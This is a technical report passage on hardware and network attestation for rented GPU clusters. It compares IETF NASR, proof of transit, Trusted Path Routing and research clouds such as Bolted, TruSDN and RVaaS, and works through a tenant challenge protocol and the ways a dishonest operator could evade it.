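Liu and colleagues define the path request as a set of required properties and don't mention a nonce, but a tenant and an operator could agree to add one. The other fixes in the first four rows are also fairly simple.

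The last row shows the relay problem again. NASR makes it worse in one respect, because the same software chooses both which switches to attest and where the traffic goes.

### Proof of transit

NASR would combine attestation with proof of transit, in which packets carry evidence of the devices they crossed. *Network Path Attestation* (Torrisi, 2025), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, explains a common method. A controller divides a secret number into shares and gives one to each device on the path. Each device adds its share to a running value in the packet, and the receiving end compares the total with the secret.

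Suppose the secret is 20, and the shares are 7 for the first leaf switch, 9 for the spine and 4 for the second leaf. A packet that crosses all three arrives with 20, while one that bypasses the spine arrives with 11. (A practical scheme also mixes in a number that changes with every packet, or an intruder could copy the value from an earlier one.)

This works against an intruder who reroutes traffic but is much less useful against a dishonest operator. If the operator's controller creates the shares, the operator has all of them and can write 20 into a packet that took any route. A tenant would want an independent verifier to create the shares and encrypt each one for a particular switch, after that switch had passed attestation. The switch would also have to keep its share secret from the operator's administrators.

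Proof of transit also can't show that a packet avoided other devices. The IETF (2025) minutes of a session on NASR record this limit. In the example, the spine could add its 9, forward the packet correctly and send a copy out of another port, and the total would still be 20. For a developer worried about stolen weights, copying is a bigger danger than rerouting, and many switches can copy traffic as an ordinary monitoring feature.

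At the same session, someone raised the issue of the cryptography's overhead. The reply was that the overhead had been very limited in an implementation on SRv6, a method for specifying a packet's route in its header. Torrisi cites another implementation that runs inside the Linux kernel. However, in a training cluster the switch's forwarding chip handles the data without passing it through Linux, so the chip would have to update every packet.

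### Sixteen possible spines

A path attestation result is easiest to interpret when there is only one path. In the example cluster, a packet from one leaf to another can cross any of 16 spines. Some networks keep each flow (a stream of packets between two endpoints) on one spine, but others move a flow when a link gets busy or spread its packets over many spines. In those networks, evidence from the two leaves and one spine might not cover the path the next packet takes.

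The tenant needs evidence from every switch that might carry its data:

- One pair of leaves: 2 leaves + 16 spines = 18 switches
- A job that uses the whole cluster: 32 leaves + 16 spines = 48 switches

Asking about each path separately would be wasteful. The 32 leaves form 496 pairs, and each pair can connect through any of 16 spines, which gives 7,936 possible paths. Each path crosses three switches, so the results would contain 23,808 entries about only 48 switches. It would be better for the tenant to ask about a set of switches and for the operator to commit to keeping the tenant's traffic within that set.

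That also limits what a dishonest orchestrator can hide. A tenant that knows the cluster's design would expect exactly 16 spines in the result, so the orchestrator couldn't simply omit a bad one, although it could still substitute a spare.

The operator could instead fix the route in advance, so that a tenant would need evidence from only three switches for each pair of leaves. But restricting a tenant to four spines would leave each leaf with eight upward links, a quarter of its normal capacity. A job that fills the cluster and sends most of its traffic between leaves needs all 16 spines to run at full speed.

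Multiple paths also complicate proof of transit. If each spine has its own share, the receiver has to accept 16 different totals. The controller could instead give all the spines the same share, which would show that a packet had crossed an approved spine without identifying which one. But a single subverted spine would then reveal the share used by all 16.

### Routing around switches that fail

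*Trusted Path Routing* (Birkholz, Voit and colleagues, 2025) proposes dealing with multiple paths by building a network only from devices that have passed a check. The customer specifies which network address ranges are sensitive, and the operator confines traffic to and from those addresses to the checked devices.

1. A central verifier checks a switch's TPM quote and gives the switch a signed result. The result grades the switch's hardware, identity and software, and can also grade its configuration.
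2. A neighboring switch sends the first one a nonce, or another proof of freshness, when they authenticate their link.
3. The first switch replies with a "stamped passport", which consists of the verifier's result and a new TPM quote containing the neighbor's nonce.
4. The neighbor checks both signatures. It also checks that the same TPM key is behind both parts and that the switch's measurements match the ones the verifier approved.
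5. If the grades are good enough, the link joins the trusted network. The routing protocol tells the other switches, and sensitive traffic avoids every link that didn't qualify.

The switches repeat the exchange regularly, so a switch can be excluded while the network is running. The draft also recommends that switches send the verifier new evidence when their measurements change, instead of waiting for the next scheduled check.

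In the example cluster, if one spine failed its check, traffic could move to the other 15, and the cluster would keep 94 percent of its capacity between leaves. But each GPU port connects to only one leaf, so excluding a failed leaf would cut 32 GPUs off from the rest of the job, and an operator would be under pressure to keep using the leaf anyway.

Neighboring switches exchange the stamped passports, but the draft defines no message that tells the customer which devices passed the check. It suggests that operators might market different levels of checking to their customers. A tenant who bought such a service would be better protected against an intruder in the switches, but would still have to rely on the operator's promise that the service was on.

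A tenant's server could try to act as the neighbor and get a passport from its leaf switch. This would have the same limits as the direct challenge outlined in RFC 9683. It wouldn't reach the spine switches, and a relay attack might still work because the draft's checks don't tie the quote to the link's encryption key.

The draft is a poor match for InfiniBand clusters because it relies on IS-IS, a routing protocol for internet-style networks. InfiniBand's subnet manager sets the routes centrally and would have to exclude the failed links itself.

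### The Torino test of configuration attestation

Start-up evidence doesn't show whether someone later configured a genuine switch to send traffic to the wrong place. For a thesis on network paths, Torrisi built a system that adds the network configuration to the evidence. It runs on SONiC, an open-source operating system for data-center switches, and uses Keylime, an open-source attestation program. The system attests a single device, not a whole path.

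A program on the switch reads the configuration from the Linux kernel every ten seconds. It collects network addresses, routes, firewall rules, tunnels and VLANs (labels that divide one physical network into several). It removes values that change in normal operation, such as packet counters. It then puts the rest in a fixed order and computes a hash. Whenever the hash changes, the program adds it to register 12 of the TPM. The verifier requests a quote and compares the register with the approved value.

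In one test, a script added VLANs, tunnels and routes to a switch. The verifier marked the switch as untrusted and reported the changes, including 21 new routes, seven tunnels and three VLANs. An administrator could use that list to tell a planned update from an attack.

Checking the configuration made attestation slower, but not by much. These are averages over 100 rounds:

| Configuration data sent | Time per round | Increase |
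|---|---|---|
| None | 1,455 ms | |
| 61.5 KB | 1,699 ms | 16.8% |
| 134 KB | 1,898 ms | 30.5% |

Reading and hashing the configuration took 363 ms for 82.5 KB and 1,059 ms for 1,088 KB, well within the ten-second interval. At the slowest rate in the table, checking all 48 switches in the example cluster one after another would take about 91 seconds, but a verifier could check many at once. The experiments used virtual TPMs, so timings on real switches may differ.

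For a tenant, this is the most useful addition to the evidence in any of these proposals, but it has gaps. An intruder who controlled the operating system could make the measuring program report the old configuration, unless the verifier also checked that program. The program reads Linux's copy of the configuration, not the forwarding chip's, so a change made directly in the chip might not appear. Torrisi acknowledges that the system leaves out the state of the routing protocols. The system also doesn't implement stamped passports or proof of transit.

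A tenant would also have difficulty verifying the approved value for a switch's configuration. A manufacturer can publish the correct hash for its firmware, but only the operator knows the correct configuration for a particular switch. The tenant could therefore learn that the configuration hadn't changed since an earlier date, but not whether it was correct then. On a shared switch, the configuration might also change whenever another customer arrives or leaves, and the tenant would have to trust the operator that each new value was legitimate.

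### Two IETF sessions and no working group

In *Network Attestation for Secure Routing (NASR)*, Liu (2024) requested a session on the idea in May 2024. The session took place that July at IETF 120 in Vancouver as a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to find out whether a topic deserves a working group.

Many participants doubted that the approach would scale. According to DNSRF's *Immediate Update from IETF 120*, one agreed that it would probably work with two operators but asked how it would work with more than ten banks and more than ten operators. Slides from the following year's session, which the IETF (2024) published with the wrong year on the title page, summarize other complaints. Critics found the use cases too broad and the terms "secure" and "trust" unclear, and they objected that the name referred to routing (choosing paths) when the work was about forwarding (what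 devices do with packets). Automatically generated minutes, *nasr* (2024), also record concerns about cost and about designs that might break when an operator adds a device.

The organizers changed the name to Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding and narrowed the plan. The group would begin with a simple, predetermined path in a network under one administration. It would exclude the public internet and any attempt to prove that traffic had avoided a given device.

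A rented cluster fits that description, except that it has many paths, and the objection about ten operators hardly applies to it. At the second session, in March 2025, someone asked whether multiple paths would cause scaling problems and was told that the group still needed to discuss what was in scope.

Participants also asked why end-to-end encryption wasn't enough. The organizers' main example was a Swiss bank whose traffic between Sion and Geneva would take the shortest route through France, contrary to banking rules. Encrypting the traffic wouldn't keep it out of France. A training tenant usually has no comparable rule about which spine switch carries its gradients, so it has much less need for evidence about the path if it can encrypt everything before the data reaches the switches.

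The IETF minutes give the results of the closing polls:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood? | 58 | 37 | 5 |
| Is it tractable? | 47 | 52 | 10 |
| Is the IETF the right place for it? | 84 | 11 | 6 |
| Should the IETF create a working group? | 55 | 45 | 7 |
| Do you agree with the proposed charter? | 34 | 57 | 14 |

Most participants thought the work belonged at the IETF, but a narrow majority of those with an opinion doubted that the problem could be solved. The area director, who oversees this part of the IETF's work, advised the organizers to do as much as possible in the existing attestation group, RATS, before trying again. They also needed to establish what the method could prove and who would implement it.

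The IETF closed the NASR effort in May 2025, according to its page *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (nasr)*. The architecture draft by Liu and colleagues expired that September, and the Trusted Path Routing draft by Birkholz and colleagues expired in January 2026. Neither was listed on the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page in May 2026. RATS was still working on related drafts, including one on using several verifiers together and another, close to approval, that lets a verifier subscribe to new evidence from network devices. A tenant could use these in a private agreement with its operator, but the two would have to define the path request and the result format themselves.

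## Research clouds that gave tenants a verifier: CloudMonatt, Bolted and TruSDN

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers built several prototype clouds that gave tenants attestation results about the operator's machines. In *CloudMonatt* (Zhang and Lee, 2015), the operator checks its own servers and sends the tenant a signed report. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) presents Bolted, in which tenants check rented physical servers with their own verifier. *TruSDN* (Paladi and Gehrmann, 2017) lets tenants attest virtual switches, which are programs that forward packets between the workloads on a server.

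None of these three systems attests a physical switch. *Routing-Verification-as-a-Service (RVaaS)* (Schiff, Thimmaraju and Schmid, 2016) proposed a fourth design, in which an independent party reads the settings of the operator's switches and answers tenants' questions about them.

| Design | Who runs the verifier | What it checks | What the tenant still trusts the operator for |
|---|---|---|---|
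| CloudMonatt | The operator | Servers and virtual machines | The verifier, the management software and the measuring parts of each server |
| Bolted | The tenant | Physical servers | Physical security and availability, plus network isolation if the tenant doesn't encrypt |
| TruSDN | The tenant | Virtual switches and the programs that use them | Availability, and a list of genuine machines |
| RVaaS | An independent party | The settings of physical switches | Sound switches and untapped cables |

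### CloudMonatt's signed reports

A CloudMonatt customer asks about a property, such as whether a virtual machine is getting its share of the processor, and doesn't have to interpret any hashes. The request passes through three of the operator's machines:

1. The customer sends the cloud's controller the virtual machine's identifier, the property and a nonce.
2. The controller looks up which server runs the virtual machine. It sends the request and the server's identifier to the Attestation Server, with a second nonce.
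3. The Attestation Server works out which measurements would show whether the property holds, and requests them from the server with a third nonce.
4. The server collects the measurements, signs them and sends them back.
5. The Attestation Server checks the signature, decides whether the property holds and sends a signed report to the controller.
6. The controller checks the report, signs it with its own key and sends it to the customer.

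The customer's nonce goes no further than the controller, so the customer has only the operator's word that the measurement is recent.

The server signs with a new key for every request. A permanent key would reveal which server hosts a virtual machine, and an attacker could then try to rent space on that server. Operators have the same worry about giving tenants the serial numbers of shared switches.

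By asking about properties, a tenant can check for things that start-up hashes can't reveal. In one of Zhang and Lee's examples, a program leaks a secret to another virtual machine by occupying the processor for long or short periods, which stand for ones and zeros. Their version sent 200 bits per second. To detect the leak, the server records how long the suspect machine runs each time, using 30 counters that each cover a one-millisecond range, from 0 to 30 milliseconds. An ordinary machine typically produces one peak, near 30 milliseconds, while a leaking one produces two. A similar service for switches could tell a tenant whether a switch was copying the tenant's packets, without revealing the switch's configuration.

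The prototype ran on OpenStack, an open-source cloud system, and emulated the security hardware in software. Attestation made virtual machines take about 20 percent longer to launch. Checking processor use as often as every five seconds didn't slow the customer's programs.

### What the formal analysis verified

Zhang and Lee assume that the operator is honest, since its reputation is at stake, but that its systems may have flaws. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, to check three kinds of properties against an attacker who controls the network:

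- Secrecy: the attacker can't learn the keys, the requested properties, the measurements or the report.
- Integrity: the attacker can't alter the properties, the measurements or the report.
- Authentication: each pair of machines that communicate can confirm each other's identity.

Szefer, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *Practical and Scalable Security Verification of Secure Architectures*, then used ProVerif to check the whole exchange from end to end, testing whether the customer always receives the correct report for that virtual machine and that property. They confirmed that this holds as long as the server, the Attestation Server and the controller are all trustworthy. If any one of them is not, the guarantee fails. A dishonest server can invent measurements, a dishonest Attestation Server can write a false report, and a dishonest controller can change a correct report before passing it on.

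The controller could forward the Attestation Server's signature along with its own, which would stop it from rewriting reports. The controller would still choose which server to measure, much as the orchestrator in the IETF's NASR proposal chooses which switches to attest.

A second analysis covered the server's internals. Only the parts that collect and sign measurements, and the channel between them, have to be trustworthy, so the guarantee holds even if the operating system is hostile. Szefer and colleagues verified these pieces separately and did not prove that they are secure together.

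The verified protocol therefore protects a customer against outsiders but not against the operator. In January, Jung (2026) asked OpenStack's developers in *Attestation service for confidential VMs* whether anyone was working on attestation. One respondent made the same point, that a verifier supplied by a cloud company doesn't help a customer who distrusts that company. The respondent added that OpenAttestation, the software on which Zhang and Lee had built their prototype, was defunct.

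Who should run the verifier is still under discussion for servers. MITRE, a US research organization, and its industry partners have released a draft framework for continuous attestation in confidential computing, with an annex on attestation services that involve the cloud provider.

### Bolted and the tenant's own verifier

Bolted divides a cloud of physical servers into separate services and lets the tenant run most of them. The operator has to run the isolation service, because it controls the switches. A cautious tenant can run both the service that installs software and the attestation program, Keylime. A new server joins the tenant's network like this:

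1. The tenant asks the isolation service for a server. The service puts it in an "airlock", a temporary network that keeps it away from other servers.
2. The server starts LinuxBoot, an open-source replacement for most of the usual firmware, and downloads Keylime's agent.
3. The agent sends a TPM quote to the tenant's Keylime verifier, which compares the hashes with a list the tenant has approved.
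4. If they match, the verifier sends the tenant's operating system and the keys for encrypting disks and network traffic. The isolation service then moves the server into the tenant's network. A server that fails goes to a pool of rejected machines.

Anyone who compiles LinuxBoot's source code gets the same file, so a tenant can read the code, compile it and confirm that the server started that program, without relying on the operator for the expected hash. The operator still supplies the expected hashes for the vendor code that remains. On servers where nobody can replace the firmware, Bolted checks the original firmware against a list of the latest versions, according to *A Secure Cloud with Minimal Provider Trust* (2019), a shorter paper on the same system.

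Keylime can also keep checking after start-up. Linux records a hash of each program it runs, and the verifier compares the record with the approved list. When Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues ran an unapproved script, Keylime detected it in under a second, and the other servers cut off the machine within about three seconds.

A tenant can withhold its keys from a server that fails attestation, or revoke them, but this would not stop a switch, which can forward packets without any key from the tenant.

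### The switches that Bolted leaves to the operator

Bolted's isolation service, the Hardware Isolation Layer, uses VLANs to separate tenants on the operator's switches. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues describe it as the only component that tenants share and can't attest. They kept it to about 3,000 lines of code and published the source so that tenants could inspect it. But a tenant who reads the code has no evidence that the operator is running that version, or that the switches are following its instructions.

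The same service publishes the identity key of each server's TPM, so a tenant can confirm it has received the server it reserved, as long as the published keys are correct. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues assume that the operator has enough internal controls that no single employee could both replace the firmware and change the published hashes. They don't try to protect a tenant if the organization as a whole decides to cheat.

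A tenant who distrusts the switches has to encrypt its traffic. Bolted does this with IPsec, a standard network encryption protocol, both between the tenant's servers and on the way to storage. It also encrypts the disks. As with encrypted NVLink, traffic patterns are still visible at the switches, and the operator can still disconnect the tenant. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues consider the risk of disconnection unavoidable because the operator controls all networking into the data center.

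### The cost in start-up time and encrypted traffic

Attestation added little to the time needed to prepare a server. With LinuxBoot installed, a server was ready in under three minutes without attestation and under four with it, an increase that Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues put at about 25 percent. LinuxBoot itself saved time, starting in 40 seconds on hardware where the ordinary firmware took about four minutes. Even with ordinary firmware, attestation and full encryption, a server was ready in about seven minutes. Foreman, a popular installation system that performs no such checks, took 1.6 times as long.

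Start-up times changed little when up to eight servers started at once but rose sharply at 16, partly because the prototype had only one airlock. A tenant starting the example cluster's 128 servers would need several airlocks.

Encrypting traffic cost much more. On a 10-gigabit network, IPsec cut the throughput between two servers almost in half, even with hardware support, and kept one processor core 60 to 80 percent busy. The effect on whole jobs depended on how much the servers had to communicate. These results come from 16 servers, and the last column applies each slowdown to a job that would otherwise take ten hours:

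| Workload | Slowdown | A ten-hour job takes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent calculations with little communication | About 18% | 11.8 hours |
| Sorting 260 GB of data (disks encrypted too) | About 30% | 13 hours |
| Conjugate gradient, a method for solving equations that needs constant communication | About 200% | 30 hours |

GPUs in a training job exchange data at every step, so training probably resembles the last row more than the first. Encrypting in the main processor would also give up the advantage of RDMA, so a tenant would want the network cards to do the encryption. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues suggest that such cards could improve their results.

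Bolted also couldn't attest the firmware of GPUs, network cards or management controllers. In 2019 there was no standard, working method for proving the state of such parts to an outsider. SPDM has since filled much of that gap.

### Keylime after Bolted

In 2019, Bolted was going into production mainly for data centers whose customers lend one another servers. Its approach didn't become a standard part of OpenStack. In the thread that Jung started, Julia Kreger recalled that someone had once submitted patches to connect Keylime to OpenStack's service for physical servers. The work stalled when the patches' author moved to other projects.

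Red Hat still ships Keylime in Red Hat Enterprise Linux. An April 2026 article on its developer site, *Agent-driven attestation*, presents a new "push" model in which the attested machine contacts the verifier. This would suit switches on a management network because a verifier outside the network would not have to connect in.

Running a verifier also carries risks. Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:2298* (2026) announced a fix for a critical Keylime flaw that let unauthorized users perform administrative operations. A tenant with its own verifier has to install such fixes promptly, because an intruder who controls the verifier might be able to make bad machines pass attestation.

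Keylime can also check physical switches. Extreme Networks supports it on its 8720 and 8520 models, which send TPM measurements and hashes of chosen files to a Keylime server at regular intervals. Torrisi's Turin configuration test also used Keylime. In both cases, the results are meant for network operators. Bolted tenants already used Keylime, so an operator could let a tenant's Keylime server check these switches without developing a new verifier. The operator would still have to give that server a safe connection to the management network.

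### TruSDN's switches in enclaves

TruSDN applies to clouds with software-defined networking, in which a central program, the network controller, sets the packet-forwarding rules for many switches. The tenant runs the controller on a machine it trusts. The virtual switches run on the operator's servers, inside enclaves created with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). An enclave is a region of memory that the processor protects from all other software on the machine, including the operating system.

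1. The tenant's controller asks a server to start a virtual switch in an enclave, and sends a nonce.
2. The processor measures the switch program as it loads. The enclave creates a key pair and puts a hash of its public key in the attestation report.
3. A special enclave from Intel signs the report, and the controller checks the signature and the measurement.
4. If both are correct, the controller encrypts the switch's network keys with the enclave's public key and sends them. Only the attested switch can decrypt them.

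The tenant's own programs also run in enclaves and go through the same check. When two of them start to communicate, the first packet goes to the controller, which gives both a new key for that connection. The operator's physical switches carry only encrypted traffic between servers.

SGX has its own version of the relay attack, which Paladi and Gehrmann call a cuckoo attack. Malware on the tenant's server forwards the challenge to an enclave on a machine in the attacker's possession, whose protection the attacker can break with physical tools. Intel's signatures normally hide which processor made them, but if one processor signs twice using the same agreed label, both signatures contain the same pseudonym. Paladi and Gehrmann propose that the operator collect a signature made with this label from each of its servers and publish the list. A tenant then asks for a signature with the same label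 and checks whether its pseudonym appears in the list.

A machine the attacker keeps off-site wouldn't be on the list. But the operator compiles the list, and a match shows only that the enclave is on one of the operator's servers, not which one. Paladi and Gehrmann couldn't test the idea because their software lacked this kind of signature.

### TruSDN's measurements

SGX hardware wasn't yet publicly available, so the prototype used the OpenSGX emulator. Encrypting the link between a switch and the controller increased the median transfer time for 100-byte messages from 0.7 to 0.8 milliseconds and reduced the transfer rate by 16 percent. The first packet of each connection took 52 percent longer, mainly because the controller had to create and distribute a key, but later packets didn't have this delay.

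These figures are weak evidence about bulk traffic because they come from short messages on hardware emulated by OpenSGX, which couldn't run multithreaded programs. Paladi and Gehrmann acknowledge that accurate measurements would require real SGX machines.

### Why enclaves don't fit a physical switch chip

A virtual switch is a program running on an ordinary processor, which also protects and measures it. The tenant chooses the program and knows its hash. In a leaf or spine switch, a specialized chip forwards packets using its own firmware and tables. The chip has no SGX, and the tenant can't replace what it runs.

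A physical switch's control software runs on a general-purpose processor, so it could run in an enclave. But the enclave's evidence would not cover the forwarding chip, and neither does a TPM quote from an InfiniBand switch. A physical switch also serves many tenants at once, so no single tenant could choose its software.

TruSDN wouldn't help much with GPU traffic on the servers either, because RDMA bypasses the processor on which the virtual switch runs.

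A follow-up, *Trust Anchors in Software Defined Networks* (Paladi, Karlsson and Elbashir, 2018), puts less in the enclave, which holds only the virtual switch's keys and the state of its encrypted connections. The server's TPM attests the rest. This version ran on real SGX hardware with a negligible effect on normal operation. It is closer to a design that a physical switch could use, because many switches have a control processor and a TPM. However, it protects the switch's connection to the controller, not the forwarding of data. It also serves the network's administrators, so the tenant no longer has the verifier that TruSDN provided.

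### Routing-Verification-as-a-Service

RVaaS checks the settings of physical switches but not their firmware. Its independent controller connects to every switch through OpenFlow, a protocol for reading and setting forwarding rules. The controller keeps a current copy of the rules and uses it to answer tenants' questions, such as which destinations their traffic can reach or which countries it passes through. Tenants can attest the controller itself.

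Suppose a tenant in the example cluster has 32 network ports and asks where packets from one of them can go:

1. The tenant sends the question as a specially marked packet over the ordinary data network. The first switch recognizes the mark and passes the packet to the RVaaS controller.
2. The controller calculates every port that the packets could reach under the current rules.
3. It sends a test message out of each of those ports and asks whatever is connected there to identify itself.
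4. It returns the signed replies to the tenant, along with the number of test messages it sent.

The tenant expects 31 replies to 31 messages, one for each of its other ports. If an intruder had configured a switch to copy the tenant's traffic to an extra port, the controller would send 32 messages. The tenant would detect the extra port from that count, even if the intruder's machine didn't reply.

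NASR's proof of transit can't detect this kind of copying. The tenant also doesn't need a connection to the management network, because it sends its query with its normal traffic. The operator can keep its network layout private, since the answer can list endpoints without revealing the paths between them.

An intruder might restore the correct rules just before each check, so RVaaS receives notice of rule changes as they happen. It can also query the switches at unpredictable times and keep a history. It can detect a bad route but can't prevent one.

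Schiff and colleagues present a design and work through two cases, checking isolation and checking location, but report no measurements. The design needs OpenFlow, so in an InfiniBand cluster the independent controller would need another way to read the routes.

RVaaS assumes that the switches report their rules truthfully and that nobody has tapped the cables. Start-up attestation checks the switches but not their rules. An independent party could check both by attesting each switch and then reading its rules over a connection tied to the attested key. This would catch an intruder who had taken over the operator's management software, but not an operator that tapped its own cables. Schiff and colleagues say it seems impossible to deal with an untrusted operator who has physical access to the network.

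## A worked example: the tenant's challenge carried by the operator

The operator can carry a tenant's nonce to a switch and bring the signed evidence back, so the tenant doesn't need a login. The protocol below is a hypothetical example that combines parts the IETF and NVIDIA have documented for other purposes.

Suppose a tenant rents the whole example cluster, so its traffic can cross any of the 48 switches. Each switch has a TPM whose keys the manufacturer has certified.

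### Forty-eight challenges an hour

Before the lease starts, the operator gives the tenant a list of the 48 switches. The list has each switch's position (leaf 1 to 32 or spine 1 to 16), its serial number and the certificate for its attestation key. The tenant gets the root certificate and the signed reference values from the manufacturer, and decides on the oldest firmware version it will accept. Each round then goes like this:

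1. The tenant generates 48 random nonces of 256 bits, one per switch, and sends them to the operator's software.
2. The operator's software checks the length and format of each nonce and passes it to the right switch over the management network, with a request for a quote.
3. The switch's TPM signs the nonce together with the start-up hashes. The switch returns this quote and its event log.
4. The operator's software forwards both to the tenant unchanged.

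The tenant makes four checks on each answer:

- The quote contains the nonce for that switch, and it arrived before a deadline of, say, 30 seconds.
- The signature matches the public key in the certificate.
- The certificate chain leads to the manufacturer's root, nobody has revoked any part of it, and the serial number is the one on the list.
- The event log adds up to the signed hashes, and its entries match the reference values for an acceptable version.

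Fedorkow and colleagues recommend similar checks, including a limit on the age of the evidence, and advise against trusting a device that fails any of them. The traffic is small:

- Signed answers per round: 48
- Signed answers per day, with hourly rounds: 48 × 24 = 1,152
- Messages per round: 48 switches × 4 messages = 192

Bundling the messages between the tenant and the operator would reduce the total from 192 messages to 98. A tenant with only four servers would need answers from 24 switches, or 576 answers a day.

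In the NVLink switch trays that NVIDIA documents, the verifier already gets the signed measurements through an intermediary, using Redfish or NVUE, and never contacts the roots of trust directly. The protocol constructed for this example adds another intermediary, which belongs to the operator.

### Why the operator can't write its own answer

Suppose leaf 12 runs an old kernel with a known flaw, and the operator wants to hide this from the tenant. It could try several things:

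| Attempt | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Replace the old kernel's hash with the new kernel's | The signature no longer matches |
| Send a quote from before someone installed the old kernel | The nonce is wrong |
| Sign an invented quote with the operator's own key | The certificate chain doesn't lead to the manufacturer |
| Send leaf 13's quote | The serial number isn't the one listed for leaf 12 |
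| Get leaf 12's identity key to sign an invented quote | The certificate isn't for an attestation key |

In the last attempt, an administrator tries to get the switch's identity key to sign a fabricated quote. This might work because the key has to sign whatever random value the other side sends when a connection opens. Manufacturers therefore give the TPM a separate attestation key, and a standard marking in the certificate can show which key is which. The tenant's program has to check for that marking.

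Both private keys stay inside the TPM, so the evidence is safe from alteration even if the operator's software handles it unencrypted. Encryption would still keep outsiders from seeing the firmware versions. The operator's software has to forward the exact bytes it receives. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that even converting a quote to another data format invalidates the signature.

### Missing answers and refusals

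If the operator leaves out a listed switch, the tenant receives 47 answers instead of 48. The tenant should treat the missing answer as a failure, because its traffic can take any of the 16 spines.

The operator could also omit the switch from the list from the start. The cluster's design makes that hard to hide, because a list of 15 spines does not account for 64 of the leaves' upward links. The tenant could also send traffic between leaves at full speed. Fifteen spines can carry at most 94 percent of it, so higher throughput would mean that another switch is carrying some of the traffic.

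Neither method would reveal an extra device on one of the cables. An operator could put a 49th switch between leaf 12 and a spine, and the 48 listed switches would all still answer correctly.

Some answers will go missing for innocent reasons. If one in 10,000 went missing this way, the tenant would lose one about every nine days, too often to stop a 1,024-GPU job each time. The tenant could send a new nonce and wait a few minutes before stopping the job, but this gives a dishonest operator time to restart an altered switch with approved firmware.

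An operator can also refuse the whole arrangement, for the secrecy and security reasons that apply to any shared switch, and the protocol can't force it to answer. The tenant's options are then to keep its data off the cluster, encrypt everything before it reaches the switches, or rent elsewhere.

### A genuine answer from a switch in a storeroom

Suppose spine 9 has serial number 1009 and runs altered firmware. A spare of the same model, serial number 2009, sits in a storeroom, connected only to power and the management network. The operator enters 2009 as spine 9's serial number on the tenant's list. Every hour, the operator forwards the challenge for spine 9 to the spare instead of to the switch that carries the tenant's data, and the spare's answer passes all four checks.

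RFC 9683's defense against relay attacks, a secure connection that ends on a switch with a known serial number, fails here.

In the constructed protocol, the operator's software opens that connection and can identify the device at the other end, while the tenant sees only the quote. The operator could instead pass the encrypted connection through, so that the tenant's own program held one end. The tenant would then know for certain that it had reached number 2009, the number on its list, but the connection would not show which cables go into that device. Fedorkow and colleagues explicitly leave connectivity out of their procedure.

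Timing the answers wouldn't help either. A TPM takes much longer to sign a quote than a message takes to cross a building, so an answer from the storeroom wouldn't be noticeably late.

The list is still useful if it was accurate at the start. Suppose it correctly gives serial number 1009 for spine 9, and three months later an intruder takes over both spine 9 and the operator's forwarding software. The intruder can't substitute the spare, because the tenant expects 1009. The tenant should keep the original list and ask for an explanation whenever a serial number changes.

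### Changes after the check

An operator could start altered firmware on spine 9 at 10:05 and return to the approved version at 10:50. The hashes would be correct at both 10:00 and 11:00. However, a quote from a current TPM also includes a count of resets, which the Trusted Path Routing draft by Birkholz and colleagues uses in its checks. That count would have gone up by two. The tenant can compare the counts between rounds and ask about any restart the operator hadn't announced. The comparison would also reveal a restart during the retry period.

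An administrator can change a switch's configuration without restarting it. At 10:05, for example, one could set spine 9 to copy the tenant's packets to another port. The start-up hashes and the reset count would stay the same, so the switch would pass at 11:00 and at every later check while still copying packets. More frequent checks wouldn't detect the change, because the quote contains nothing about the configuration.

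The Torino test of configuration attestation suggests a partial fix. The test program added a hash of each new configuration to a TPM register, which nobody can return to an earlier value without restarting the switch. Turning the copying on and off again would therefore leave a trace, unless it happened within the ten seconds between two readings. But the tenant would still need a way to tell an improper change from a routine one. The start-up hashes would also miss an intruder who runs code only in the switch's memory, since RFC 9683 doesn't cover continuous checking of running software.

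### Proof of Cloud and its trusted data center

Confidential virtual machines have a relay problem too. The processor's evidence shows which code is running but not where the machine is. This matters because an attacker with physical access can extract attestation keys using equipment that costs less than $1,000. A dishonest company could tell its customers that its service runs in a well-known cloud but run it on a server in its basement.

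Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose tying the virtual machine to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. On a rented physical server, it works like this:

1. When the server starts, its TPM records the firmware and operating system. An Intel feature called TXT adds the hypervisor and the program that provides a virtual TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those records match the approved software. The physical TPM signs a hash of that key.
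3. The confidential virtual machine puts the same hash in its own evidence, which Intel's hardware signs.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives the virtual machine's evidence and the virtual TPM's quote. It checks that the hash matches the key behind the quote, that the two sets of measurements agree, and that the physical TPM's certificate comes from the cloud provider.

In the main attack this addresses, the virtual machine runs in the basement while its host forwards TPM requests to a real cloud server. The measurements alone wouldn't expose it, because two servers with identical software produce identical values. The provider's certificate identifies the machine, and the hash ties the virtual machine to that machine's virtual TPM. The argument seems to assume that the approved software in the cloud serves only virtual machines on its own server. Rezabek and colleagues give a formal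 proof that assumes nobody tampers with the hardware. Their prototype on Google Cloud added little overhead.

A verifier has to trust Intel, the TPM and the cloud provider's physical security. It also has to trust the provider to certify only TPMs in its own data centers. Rezabek and colleagues reason that a provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain from attacking its own servers. If the provider also runs the virtual TPM, as in an ordinary managed cloud, the tie to the data center depends on the provider's good conduct instead of sealed hardware keys.

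These assumptions make the design a poor match for the switch problem. The design treats the data center as a neutral party that vouches for a server someone else operates, but the tenant in the worked example wants to check the data center itself. The spare switch in the storeroom could have a valid certificate from the provider, because it is in the provider's building. The third step is more useful because in it one attested device includes another's key in its own evidence.

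### Five remedies and their availability

| Remedy | What it could expose | In products |
|---|---|---|
| Link keys tied to attested identities | A spare that answers for a switch in use | Link encryption is on sale; the IETF documents only outline the tie to attestation |
| Neighbor reports from attested network cards | Wrong cables or an outdated list | Hopper NVSwitches can report their GPUs; NVIDIA's InfiniBand quotes have no such field |
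| Signed inventory | A device that the operator never registered | For some servers |
| Independent inspection | A false list, on the day of the visit | For some servers |
| Contract terms | Nothing directly, but they give a refusal or a false list consequences | Open to negotiation |

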